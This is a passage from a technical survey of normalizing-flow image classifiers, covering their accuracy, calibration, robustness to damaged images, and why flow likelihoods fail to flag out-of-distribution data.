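Ardizzone and colleagues built four sets of OOD images. The first two were altered CIFAR-10 images, one set with colours rotated by 54 degrees in colour space and the other with faint random noise added. The third set contained hand drawings of the CIFAR-10 classes from the QuickDraw collection, given random colours, and the fourth contained ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The group's code, vislearn's *IB-INN* (2020), has a configuration file for every experiment and uses Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, for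 the fourth set.

They scored the class posterior by how much its average entropy rose on OOD images. They scored the density by the AUROC of the typicality test on single images, which flags a likelihood that is either unusually low or unusually high.

| OOD images | Entropy rise, ResNet | Entropy rise, IB-INN (γ = 1) | AUROC, density-only flow | AUROC, IB-INN (γ = 1) | AUROC, label term only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
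| Rotated colours | 0.16 | 0.43 | 70.7% | 78.8% | 57.0% |
| Drawings | 0.20 | 0.40 | 85.7% | 67.3% | 90.3% |
| Added noise | 0.00 | 0.10 | 91.1% | 77.2% | 50.2% |
| Downscaled ImageNet | 0.34 | 0.61 | 55.8% | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.38 | 74.5% | 68.8% | 61.3% |

The average entropy rise is twice as large for the IB-INN as for the ResNet. Both rises are small compared with the 2.30 nats of a uniform guess, so on average neither model came close to maximum uncertainty on unfamiliar images. Higher entropy is also not clearly the right response to every one of these sets, since a horse that is recoloured, drawn or overlaid with faint noise should still be classified as a horse. If the ResNet still classified the noisy photographs correctly, its unchanged entropy was appropriate. ImageNet is the best of the four sets for testing the response to unfamiliar images, because many of its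 photographs show objects outside the ten classes. The IB-INN's advantage is large there too, 0.61 against 0.34.

The density is a weaker detector of out-of-distribution images than the average AUROCs suggest. These averages are geometric means, and the ordinary mean for the IB-INN would be 69.5%, but the variation between datasets matters more than the choice of mean. On ImageNet the IB-INN's AUROC is 54.6%, barely better than guessing, and even the flow trained only on density reaches just 55.8%. The model trained only on the label term has the best score on drawings, although it never trained on density, but it scores at chance level on noise. The average therefore depends heavily on which kinds of out-of-distribution image the researchers chose to include.

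Adding the label term also made the density a worse detector overall. The AUROC fell by 18 points on drawings and 14 on noise from γ = 0 to γ = 1, but rose by 8 on rotated colours. The plain flow with learned means averaged 73.9%, 5 points higher than the IB-INN, though Ardizzone and colleagues call the IB-INN and the plain flows comparable at detection. A reviewer of their paper called the detection score "marginal" and the calibration results very convincing.

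The table doesn't show whether a flow's density detects unfamiliar images better than softmax confidence does, because it gives no AUROC for the softmax models. Ardizzone and colleagues define detection through the density, which a softmax network lacks. They could also have ranked images by entropy, which every model in the comparison provides. On noisy images the ResNet's average entropy didn't rise at all, so entropy would probably have been a poor detector there. But for both the ResNet and the IB-INN, entropy rose most on the ImageNet photographs, where the density was almost useless. An average rise can't be converted into an AUROC, but the IB-INN's class probabilities may have detected ImageNet images better than its density did. Densities fail on such images for reasons that apply to flows in general.

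### Inside the latent space

Because a flow is invertible, Ardizzone and colleagues could look at what the classifier had learned. They projected the latent codes onto a plane and found that the clusters of different classes moved apart as γ increased, but clusters of easily confused classes, such as cars and trucks, stayed connected. This helps explain the good calibration at middling probabilities, since an ambiguous image can land between two nearby clusters. In FlowGMM, by contrast, the random means were all about equally far apart.

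As the colours of one test image were gradually rotated, its code moved steadily away from the centre of its cluster, even though the flow had not been trained on such images. The IB-INN's density did better on this kind of shift than the density-only flow's.

Images generated from the class Gaussians gave some indication of which features the classifier uses. For the frog class the flow produced only textures, and Ardizzone and colleagues infer that it recognizes frogs by texture alone. Sample quality fell quickly as γ grew, faster than the quality of images interpolated between two real ones. They attribute this to sampling near the learned class means, where the flow saw little training data because most real codes lie some way from the means. The flow trained with the plain loss produced similar, generic-looking images for every class, as one would expect if its class means had collapsed.

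### CIFAR-100

Ardizzone and colleagues repeat the comparison on CIFAR-100 in their supplement. They trained the IB-INN at γ = 0.1, 1 and 10, and found that the models at the two larger values behaved almost the same as one trained on the label loss alone. The label loss is larger with 100 classes, so the same γ gives it more influence. The table therefore uses γ = 0.1.

| Model | Error | Bits per dimension | ECE | Maximum calibration error | Entropy rise | Average AUROC |
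|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, plain maximum likelihood | 97.92% | 4.82 | 1.02% | 95.63% | −0.04 | 70.3% |
| Flow, maximum likelihood, fixed means | 69.28% | 5.07 | 0.75% | 89.74% | 0.00 | 68.8% |
| IB-INN, γ = 0.1 | 42.57% | 4.94 | 0.58% | 7.04% | 0.50 | 68.3% |
| IB-INN, label term only | 33.78% | 18.44 | 0.62% | 16.76% | 0.58 | 58.3% |
| Invertible softmax network | 37.54% | – | 0.63% | 19.85% | 0.51 | – |
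| ResNet | 29.27% | – | 0.65% | 20.57% | 0.60 | – |

The compromise reduces accuracy more here than on CIFAR-10. The IB-INN's error rate is 13.3 percentage points higher than the ResNet's, and the flow trained with plain maximum likelihood does hardly better than guessing, which would be wrong 99% of the time. The IB-INN's density, though, is only 0.12 bits per dimension worse than that of the flow trained without labels, which also scored 4.82.

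This table also shows the weakness of the ECE column. A flow that is wrong on 98% of the images has an ECE of only 1.02%, because 99 of the 100 probabilities for each image are tiny numbers for wrong classes. The other models all fall between 0.58% and 0.75%, close to the half a percentage point that the bin centres alone can produce. Maximum calibration error is again lower for the IB-INN than for the ResNet, at 7.04% against 20.57%. Integrated calibration error is also lower, at 4.28% against 10.16%, but by a smaller factor than on CIFAR-10.

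The IB-INN lost its advantage in entropy on the harder dataset, where its entropy rose by 0.50 on unfamiliar images and the ResNet's by 0.60. Ardizzone and colleagues are cautious about small differences in this score because accuracy and calibration also affect it. Still, the doubling on CIFAR-10 was one of the main arguments for the IB-INN's uncertainty estimates, and it did not carry over. The density was no better at detecting near OOD images either. On downscaled ImageNet, the IB-INN's AUROC was 50.8%, about the same as random guessing.

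Mackowiak and colleagues, from the same group, later applied this loss to full-size ImageNet photographs. Their β is a rescaled weight like γ, so β = 1 in their work is not the plain maximum-likelihood case.

### A later flow on the same datasets

Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues (*This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, 2024) trained ProtoFlow, a flow classifier that is more accurate than the IB-INN. They started from DenseFlow, a strong density model pretrained on small ImageNet images, and gave each class ten Gaussians instead of one. Their main loss is cross-entropy, with an added likelihood term on slightly altered copies of the training images. At test time, they averaged predictions over five altered copies of each image and 100 random draws of the noise that DenseFlow adds inside the network.

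ProtoFlow reached 91.54% accuracy and 3.95 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, against 89.73% and 5.25 for the IB-INN. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 69.80% and 5.03 for ProtoFlow, against 57.43% and 4.94 for the IB-INN. The pretraining on extra images makes it hard to say how much of the gain comes from the design. The ten Gaussians per class probably contributed little, because removing 78% of them on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only 0.41 points.

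ProtoFlow appears to be much worse calibrated than the IB-INN on CIFAR-10, although Carmichael and colleagues describe its calibration error as relatively low. Their results table lists an ECE of 0.083 for ProtoFlow and 0.54 for the IB-INN, but the IB-INN's figure is a percentage and ProtoFlow's appears to be a fraction, which would make it 8.3%. ProtoFlow's error rate is 8.46% on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 its ECE is 0.292 and its error rate 30.2%. ECEs this close to the error rates suggest that ProtoFlow gives nearly every prediction a probability close to 1, as FlowGMM did before Izmailov and colleagues fitted its variance.

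## A flow classifier on ImageNet

Mackowiak and colleagues (CVPR 2021) trained flow classifiers on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, which fall into 1,000 classes. Each photograph has 150,528 dimensions, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR image. They trained the flows with the IB-INN loss, using one unit-variance Gaussian per class and a weight β on the label term, and compared them with ResNet-50, a standard softmax classifier with 50 layers.

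### Making a ResNet-50 invertible

The flow copies the layout of ResNet-50, with a coupling block for each residual block. A Haar wavelet transform replaces max-pooling and turns each patch of four pixels into an average and three differences. A cosine transform replaces the final average pooling, as in the IB-INN. It turns each of the flow's 3,072 final feature maps, which have 7 by 7 values, into the map's average and 48 numbers that describe the remaining pattern. A ResNet-50 keeps only the averages of its 2,048 maps.

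The latent code therefore has 150,528 coordinates, and learning 1,000 class means independently would take about 150 million parameters, far more than the network itself has. Mackowiak and colleagues learned the 3,072 coordinates that hold the averages separately for each class. They built the other coordinates of each class mean from 128 shared vectors, weighted differently for each class, which reduced the total to about 22 million parameters. When they set these coordinates to zero, accuracy fell by several percentage points, so the spatial pattern in the feature maps also carries information about the class.

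The flow's coupling blocks have 55.4 million parameters, and the ResNet's blocks have 23.5 million. One forward pass takes 9.1 billion operations for the flow and 4.1 billion for the ResNet. With the class means and the ResNet's output layer included, the flow has 77.5 million parameters and the ResNet 25.6 million. On CIFAR-10, Ardizzone and colleagues gave all their networks the same number of parameters, so the ImageNet comparison favors the flow more than the CIFAR-10 comparison does.

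### From density model to classifier

Mackowiak and colleagues trained one flow for each of seven values of β, plus one on density alone (β = 0). At β = ∞, only the label term remains. Each accuracy is based on predictions averaged over ten crops of each image. The third column gives the accuracies that Carmichael and colleagues obtained when they tried to reproduce the results for ProtoFlow.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy, reproduction | Bits per dimension | Overconfidence error |
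|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, β = 0 | – | – | 2.59 | – |
| Flow, β = 1 | 67.30% | 25.30% | 4.34 | 3.87 |
| Flow, β = 2 | 71.73% | 0.56% | 6.14 | 4.13 |
| Flow, β = 4 | 73.69% | 0.21% | 8.72 | 4.31 |
| Flow, β = 8 | 74.59% | 0.12% | 12.35 | 4.73 |
| Flow, β = 16 | 75.54% | 0.76% | 17.43 | 4.15 |
| Flow, β = 32 | 76.18% | 36.81% | 22.68 | 4.94 |
| Flow, β = ∞ | 76.27% | 74.40% | 47.01 | 5.12 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.40% | – | – | 6.75 |

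In the original results, the flow trained only to classify comes within 1.1 percentage points of the ResNet's accuracy, and at β = 1 the density term lowers accuracy by another 9 points. On CIFAR-10, most of the loss came from the invertible architecture instead. The larger flow probably explains part of this difference.

As β increases, the density gets worse much faster than the accuracy improves. Going from β = 1 to β = 2 adds 4.4 points of accuracy and 1.8 bits per dimension, while going from β = 16 to β = 32 adds only 0.6 points and another 5.3 bits. From β = 4 upwards, the flow scores worse than the 8 bits per dimension of a uniform distribution over pixel values. Only the flows at β = 1 and β = 2 are useful as both classifiers and density models. Even at β = 1, the density is 1.75 bits per dimension worse than at β = 0, or about 263,000 bits per image. The corresponding loss for the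 IB-INN on CIFAR-10 was 0.45 bits per dimension.

The reproduction casts doubt on most of these figures. Carmichael and colleagues got less than 1% accuracy at four of the seven settings; guessing among the 1,000 classes gives 0.1%. They continued training the β = 8 model for ten epochs with the published script, and its accuracy stayed below 1%. A public report of the problem had been open since 2021. They add that Peters (2022) could not reproduce the accuracies either, in *Extending explainability of generative classifiers with prototypical parts*, a master's thesis that builds on the same network.

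Ordinary variation between training runs can't reduce an accuracy of 74% to chance level, so the published weights or code probably contain a fault. The original measurements may still be right, but nobody outside the group seems to have confirmed them for any model with a usable density. The β = ∞ model came close to the original result, at 74.40%. Carmichael and colleagues decided against building ProtoFlow on this network because the only model that classified well in their tests had no generative ability.

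### Errors among the most confident predictions

The expected calibration error over all classes, which hardly distinguished the models on CIFAR-100, is even less informative on ImageNet. Every model in the comparison, including the ResNet, scored 0.16% or 0.17%.

Mackowiak and colleagues therefore also measured an overconfidence error, which covers only predictions with a confidence of at least 99.7%. A calibrated classifier would be wrong in at most 0.3% of these cases, and the overconfidence error is the actual error rate divided by 0.3%. The flow at β = 1 had an overconfidence error of 3.87, so about 1.2% of its most confident predictions were wrong. The ResNet's was 6.75, or about 2.0% wrong. Both models are overconfident, but the flow is less so. The overconfidence error mostly grows with β, although the flow at β = 16 is an exception.

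The largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin was 7.72% for the ResNet and between 3.13% and 5.54% for the flows, with no clear trend in β. The flows' advantage was much smaller than on CIFAR-10, where the IB-INN's gap was one-ninth of the ResNet's.

Part of that advantage may come from label smoothing, which Mackowiak and colleagues list as an addition to the standard ResNet recipe. They use a factor of 0.05, the same as for the IB-INN, which discourages predictions above 99.7% confidence. If the ResNet trained on unsmoothed labels, the comparison mixes the effect of smoothing with that of the generative design. They don't report how many of each model's predictions exceeded 99.7%, or how the ResNet would score after temperature scaling.

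Their own explanation is that the flow places the means of similar classes close together in latent space, so the classes' Gaussians overlap and many images must have their probability split between classes. For tabby cats and tiger cats, the overlap alone implies an average uncertainty of 20%, which corresponds to two means about 1.7 standard deviations apart, far closer than FlowGMM's random means. Even the β = ∞ flow, whose loss is essentially the same as the ResNet's, has a lower overconfidence error than the ResNet.

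### Damaged photographs

To test robustness, Mackowiak and colleagues used a standard benchmark that damages ImageNet's validation images in 15 ways, including noise, blur, simulated weather and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The benchmark divides a model's error rate for each type of damage by that of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and averages the results into a mean corruption error, on which AlexNet scores 100.

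The ResNet scored 78.2. The flows scored 98.5 at β = 1, 92.5 at β = 2 and 83.4 at β = ∞, so none was more accurate on damaged images than the ResNet. The flows' lower accuracy on clean images doesn't fully explain this. A relative version of the score, which counts only the additional errors that the damage causes, was 119 at β = 2 against 109 for the ResNet. Earlier work on simpler data had found that generative classifiers are more robust than discriminative ones to changes in the data, but Mackowiak and colleagues conclude that this doesn't hold on ImageNet.

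The flow's predictions became less certain on damaged images. At β = 2, their average entropy rose by 1.75, about 16% more than the ResNet's rise of 1.51. The difference was larger on CIFAR-10, where the IB-INN's entropy rose twice as much as the ResNet's. The β = 2 flow also made more mistakes than the ResNet on the damaged images, so greater uncertainty was warranted.

To detect out-of-distribution images, Mackowiak and colleagues adapted the typicality test. The training log-likelihoods on ImageNet are very skewed, so the researchers set the upper and lower thresholds to cut off equal shares of the training images. An image at the 5th percentile of the training likelihoods therefore ranks among the most unusual 10%, because the test treats the top 5% as equally unusual. The table shows the AUROC for eight of the 15 types of damage.

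| Damage | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 8 | β = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 98.0% | 98.5% | 94.6% | 40.6% |
| Fog | 94.8% | 96.5% | 87.8% | 36.1% |
| Lower contrast | 96.7% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 48.5% |
| Defocus blur | 95.7% | 87.8% | 56.9% | 42.8% |
| Pixelation | 63.0% | 61.0% | 65.1% | 47.9% |
| JPEG compression | 66.2% | 51.2% | 49.1% | 47.0% |
| Higher brightness | 44.7% | 44.1% | 45.1% | 44.3% |
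| Snow | 38.1% | 30.9% | 37.6% | 40.9% |
| Average over all 15 | 77.5% | 73.6% | 65.9% | 44.2% |

The average of 73.6% at β = 2 reflects near-perfect detection of noise and fog but failure on snow, frost and brightness. The AUROC of 30.9% on snow means that snowy photographs tend to have likelihoods nearer the middle of the training likelihoods than undamaged photographs do, so a user who relied on the density would trust them more. At β = ∞, training ignores the density, and detection is no better than guessing for any type of damage.

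Mackowiak and colleagues call the β = 2 flow their most robust classifier, partly because of its detection score. They list an average AUROC of 67.9% at β = 1, but the 15 individual figures for that model average 75.6%. The listed average is probably a mistake, and detection seems to have declined steadily as β increased.

The measured size of the network's receptive field, the part of the image that influences a given feature, may help to explain which damage the density detects. At β = 4 and below, each final feature responds mainly to a region about 64 pixels wide, the width that the downsampling steps would produce without any spatial convolutions. At higher β, the region is closer to that of an ordinary classifier. Mackowiak and colleagues suggest that local detail matters more for the likelihood than long-range structure. Such a model should therefore detect noise and blur, which change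 local detail across the whole image.

All of these OOD images are damaged ImageNet photographs. A snowy picture of a fox still belongs to one of the 1,000 classes, and a good classifier should label it correctly. This experiment therefore doesn't test whether the density would flag an animal outside those classes, or a different kind of image such as an X-ray. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the IB-INN's density was close to chance at detecting the hardest OOD set, downscaled ImageNet photographs, so good detection of noise is no reason to expect good detection of new classes.

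Mackowiak and colleagues also made small changes to images, chosen to force a wrong label. The changes needed to fool the flow were about twice as large as those needed to fool the ResNet. The density of the β = 2 flow detected the altered images with an AUROC of 77%, but an attack that also targeted the detector reduced this to 37%. The flow assigned almost 100% confidence to its wrong labels.

### What the latent space adds to an uncertain prediction

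In an illustration by Mackowiak and colleagues, a softmax classifier is unsure whether each of two images shows a cat or a dog. It gives the first image 55% for cat and 45% for dog, and the second 42% and 58%. These probabilities don't show how well either image fits the classes, but a generative classifier's class densities do. They are 6.3 and 6.1 for the first image, which fits both classes well, and 0.014 and 0.017 for the second, which fits neither.

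The difference is visible in latent space. The choice between cat and dog depends only on a code's position along the line between the two class means, not on its distance from that line. An ambiguous pet and a meaningless image can therefore both lie halfway between the means, but the meaningless image should lie much farther from the line. Mackowiak and colleagues plot real photographs this way, with position along the line between the two most probable classes on the horizontal axis and distance from the line on the vertical axis. The plot measures distance only in the space spanned by the means of the five most probable classes, so it may not show that a code is unusual in one of the many other directions. The flow's explanation is also limited by the quality of its density estimate, which wouldn't identify a snowy photograph as unusual.

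The same geometry can be used to map where in the image the evidence for a class lies. The cosine transform at the end of the flow preserves distances, so the squared distance from a code to a class mean can be written as a sum over the 49 positions of the final feature maps. The log-posterior is then the exact sum of a contribution from each position. In a photograph that the flow labelled "bow tie" with 93.8% probability, the map for that class highlights the tie and the map for "sunglasses" highlights the glasses. The denominator of Bayes' rule is the same for all classes and can be divided among the positions in different ways. Mackowiak and colleagues chose the division that gave the best visual contrast.

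Because a flow is invertible, one can change an image's code and run the flow backwards to see what image the new code produces. *ECINN* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) uses this to create counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change to get a different label. It averages the codes of all training images that the classifier assigns to the current class, does the same for the target class, and moves the picture's code along the difference between the averages. A formula gives the step that puts the code exactly on the boundary between the two classes, and a longer step produces an image that the classifier confidently assigns to the target class. This takes one pass through the flow in each direction, while some methods for ordinary classifiers query the network up to a thousand times. The paper tests the method on digits and photographs of faces, which are much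 simpler than ImageNet.

### Later flow classifiers

Carmichael and colleagues also trained ProtoFlow on datasets with finer distinctions between classes than CIFAR, starting from a pretrained flow that accepts images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. ProtoFlow reached 59.80% accuracy with an ECE of 14.1% on photographs of 102 kinds of flower, and 53.58% accuracy with an ECE of 45.9% on photographs of cat and dog breeds. The ECE on the pets was close to the error rate of 46.4%, so the model was almost always certain, as on CIFAR. It was much less overconfident on the flowers. Carmichael and colleagues found it hard to prevent overfitting on both datasets.

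On a dataset of 200 bird species, ProtoFlow's accuracy was 50.58%, against 76.42% for ProtoPNet, a classifier that compares parts of an image with learned examples. ProtoPNet used images of 224 by 224 pixels, which contain much more detail than the images ProtoFlow used.

Applied work has tended to apply a flow to the output of a conventional network instead of to the pixels. *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation* (Cao, Krieger et al., 2025) sorts 17,736 telescope images into ten types of galaxy. An encoder compresses each image, and a flow with one Gaussian per class, trained with the information bottleneck loss at β = 3, classifies part of the compressed code. A decoder produces counterfactual images from altered codes.

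The accuracy was about 80% overall, but only 41% for disturbed galaxies, which are diffuse and resemble several other types. The model also had trouble telling tightly wound spirals from loosely wound ones. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which removes fine structure before the flow receives the code. The flow's density therefore describes compressed features rather than images, so an unusual detail that the encoder drops can't lower the density. They report accuracy and the similarity between original and altered images, but no calibration error.

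*Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) introduced TARFlow, which achieved a better likelihood on 64-by-64 ImageNet images than any previous model, including Glow (3.81 bits per dimension) and a flow-matching model (3.31). Chen and colleagues later measured its accuracy as a classifier at only about 40% when it was trained on likelihood alone.

*Pretrained Reversible Generation as Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2025) instead reuses a pretrained generative model as a feature extractor. It reaches 78% accuracy on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, compared with 76.27% for Mackowiak and colleagues' best flow at 224 by 224. Because the pretrained model supplies features for a classification task, this result doesn't show how accurately class densities and Bayes' rule would classify the same images.

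## Flows that give unfamiliar images higher likelihood than their training data

A flow classifier can use its density to reject an unfamiliar image only if that density is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that it is often high. Their small Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.46 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 test photographs but only 2.39 for the house numbers of SVHN, which were not in its training data. That is about 3,300 fewer bits per image, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A Glow trained on SVHN needed 2.06 bits per dimension for SVHN images, so the CIFAR-10 model needed only 16% more.

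A Glow trained on the clothing images of FashionMNIST also gave MNIST digits a higher likelihood (1.83 bits per dimension) than clothing (2.96). Histograms show the whole set of unfamiliar images shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images can't explain the averages. Nalisnick and colleagues also found this effect, known as the likelihood paradox, in Real NVP, in two other kinds of density model, and in flows trained on ImageNet or on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The effect is not symmetric, since a flow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN.

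*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) reports the AUROC of raw likelihood as a detector on ten pairs of datasets.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Real NVP | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.0% | 52.9% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 69.1% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 10.8% | 13.3% |
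| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 72.1% | 80.2% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 99.99% | 99.96% |
| MNIST | NotMNIST | 99.99% | 100.0% |

Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would raise Glow's score for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 5.5% to 94.5%, but it would lower the score for SVHN against CIFAR-10 from 99.1% to 0.9%. A user who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar image to expect can't tell whether to flag high or low likelihoods.

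This affects flow classifiers because they use the same density to decide which inputs to reject. With the hybrid model's rejection rule, a CIFAR-10 classifier would accept practically every house number and assign it a class such as frog or truck. Nalisnick and colleagues had tested the rule on two pairs, MNIST against NotMNIST and SVHN against CIFAR-10, but the likelihood of an ordinary flow already scores above 98% on both. Those tests therefore provide little evidence about the harder direction, CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

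### Simple images and low variance

Nalisnick and colleagues examined the two terms of the flow's log-likelihood separately. The latent density was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10, as one would hope, but the log-determinant was higher by a wider margin, so house numbers had the higher total likelihood. They then trained a Glow with coupling layers that only shift and never scale, which makes the log-determinant the same for every image. House numbers still had the higher likelihood, so a varying log-determinant can't be the whole cause. Averaging five separately trained flows changed almost nothing. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training.

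For this constant-volume flow, they could estimate the gap by approximating the log-density with a quadratic around the average image. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average images, so only the variances matter:

average log p(SVHN) − average log p(CIFAR-10) ≈ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian and each α depends on the weights for one colour channel. The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds SVHN's in the three channels, summed over the 1,024 pixel positions. Since the α's are squared, no choice of weights can make the gap negative.

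A one-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Suppose the training data follow a standard Gaussian and the model matches it exactly. Points from this distribution have an average log-density of −1.42. Points from a Gaussian with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1 average −0.92, because they all lie near the peak. Over 3,072 independent dimensions, the difference grows to about 1,500 nats. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a similar relationship between image datasets, writing that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

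The explanation's predictions hold for other datasets. ImageNet has the highest variance of the colour datasets compared, and a flow trained on it gives both CIFAR datasets and SVHN higher likelihood than ImageNet. SVHN, which has the lowest variance, gets by far the highest likelihood. Moving the pixel values of any image towards mid-grey raises its likelihood. The most likely inputs found were images of a single constant colour, at only 0.59 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 flow. However, the quadratic approximation is crude, and the formula covers only constant-volume flows, so it does not explain what Glow's scaling layers contribute.

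### Coupling layers that predict pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues look for the cause in the architecture. They first prove that the training objective alone doesn't determine the density a model gives to unfamiliar images. For any bounded density model and any finite set of unfamiliar images, they construct a new model that keeps the original density in tiny balls around the training images, which together hold at most half of the probability, and moves all the rest into tiny balls around the unfamiliar images. The new model has the same training likelihood as the old one, but its density on the unfamiliar images can be arbitrarily high. A flow's behaviour away from its training data must therefore depend on the kinds of solution that its architecture and training favour.

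Training pushes a coupling layer towards large scales because they raise the log-determinant. But a large scale also moves the latent code away from the centre of the Gaussian, which lowers the density. A layer can avoid this loss if its shift first cancels most of each pixel's value, which requires predicting the pixel from the half of the image that the layer copies. If the prediction is off by 0.01, the layer can multiply the error by 100 and still get a value near 1, which adds 4.6 nats for that pixel. If the prediction is off by 0.1, the gain is 2.3 nats. An image therefore has a high likelihood when its pixels are easy to predict in this way.

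Real NVP's checkerboard pattern makes prediction easy because every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, which usually have similar colours. The layers that split the image by channel also make prediction easy, because the flow has already moved neighbouring pixels into different channels. This works whatever the image shows, and in a Real NVP trained on clothing, the layers predicted the hidden pixels of digits as well as those of clothes. The scales were largest in plain backgrounds and patches of one colour, which are common in images of digits and house numbers.

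Kirichenko and colleagues also found a less obvious way for flows to give unfamiliar images high likelihood. They trained a three-layer flow on images of clothing, with each layer changing the top or bottom half of the image using only the other half. Such a flow should not be able to predict the top of a handwritten 7 from the bottom. The first layer did predict the missing half badly, but the second and third reconstructed theirs almost perfectly, even for digits. This happens because the first layer encodes information about the top half in small changes to the bottom half, and the second layer decodes it, which they call co-adaptation.

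If these two shortcuts cause the paradox, blocking them should reduce it, and it did somewhat. The researchers tried a masking pattern that divides the image into quarters, so that information about a quarter has to pass through several layers before it can return there. With that pattern, a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits. In another test, they gave the networks inside the coupling layers a bottleneck of 10, 50 or 100 numbers. Clothing again had higher likelihood than digits, and its likelihood stayed about the same as the bottleneck narrowed. On CelebA, house numbers still had slightly higher likelihood than faces with either change.

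Flows have the capacity to separate datasets. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained Real NVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA, it separated the two cleanly. But it gave SVHN, which was not used in training, about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

The contents of the input also matter. A Real NVP trained on features from an ImageNet classifier, instead of pixels, separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 73.3% and reached at least 99.98% on the other five pairings of CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN. The 1,792 features are more than half as many as the pixel values, so high dimension alone can't explain the failure on pixels. On two tables of particle-physics measurements, with 15 and 50 columns, flows trained on one class distinguished it from the other with AUROCs between 71% and 88%.

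### A density depends on the coordinates

These causes all concern what a real flow learns, but Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even an exact density would not be enough to guarantee outlier detection. They start from the principle that an invertible map preserves all the information about an object, so an outlier should remain an outlier after the map is applied. Density breaks this principle because the change-of-variables formula multiplies it by a factor that varies from point to point.

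Replacing a number by its percentile is one such map. If x follows a standard Gaussian, its percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a density of 1 everywhere. A value five standard deviations out then has the same density as the median, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish them. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any choice of scores for the points, some invertible map gives each point a density equal to its score, and the map needs to stretch only one coordinate. They also prove that even when the overall distribution must stay the same, some invertible map swaps the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier. This matters for flows because they map their data to a fixed Gaussian. Even when the latent distribution is a standard Gaussian, ordinary images may not have ordinary codes.

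They also construct an example using pixel colours. Nearly all pixels are shades of black spread over a cube of colours 10 units wide, about one in 1,000 is white and lies in a cube 1 unit wide, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. (The paper prints the white share as 1001⁻³, but the equal densities it reports require 1/1,001.) The white pixels stand out to any viewer, but they have the same density as the black ones, about 0.001, because they are about 1,000 times rarer and occupy a volume 1,000 times smaller. A density threshold would flag only the grey pixels, which nobody would notice.

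The theorems show that misleading coordinates exist, but they don't show that pixel values are such coordinates or predict that simple images in particular will score high. They also assume that the density is positive everywhere. Le Lan and Dinh mention a concurrent paper that assumes familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap and therefore attributes the paradox to errors in the model. Both explanations can hold in practice, since a real flow fits imperfectly and uses arbitrary coordinates. A ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the coordinates, because both densities contain the same volume factor and it cancels, as it does in the class posterior.

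### Entropy and volume

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give an account that needs only one line of algebra. For images from any distribution Q, the average log-likelihood under a model p splits into two parts:

average log p(x) = −KL(Q‖p) − H(Q)

The first part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model fits Q. The second, the entropy H(Q), measures how unpredictable the images of Q are, whatever the model. A detector needs the first part, but the second can outweigh it. Measurements by Nalisnick and colleagues give a rough size for both parts. An SVHN-trained flow encoded house numbers in 2.06 bits per dimension, so their entropy can't be much higher than that. The CIFAR-10 flow took 2.39, so its misfit on house numbers is at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image. That is strong evidence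 that the images don't come from CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-10 photographs are so much harder to predict that the flow still needs 3,300 more bits per image for them than for house numbers.

This also suggests why comparing two models can work. The entropy H(Q) appears in the average log-likelihood under each model, so subtracting one average from the other cancels it and leaves only the difference between the two misfits.

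*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) explains how a flow trained on CIFAR-10 can give house numbers a high density yet never generate samples that look like them. Probability is density times volume, so both can be true if the high density covers almost no volume. For example, a region with a density of a million and a volume of 10⁻¹² has a probability of only one in a million. Simple images vary in few directions (they have a low local intrinsic dimension), so the high density around them covers little volume. This is why the paradox appears only when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data.

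As a fix, the same work proposes estimating the local intrinsic dimension at each image and flagging images that combine a high likelihood with a low dimension. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) point out in *The Signal in the Noise* that this estimate requires the full Jacobian, which is manageable for Glow but takes far too much computation for large modern flows.

### The typicality test

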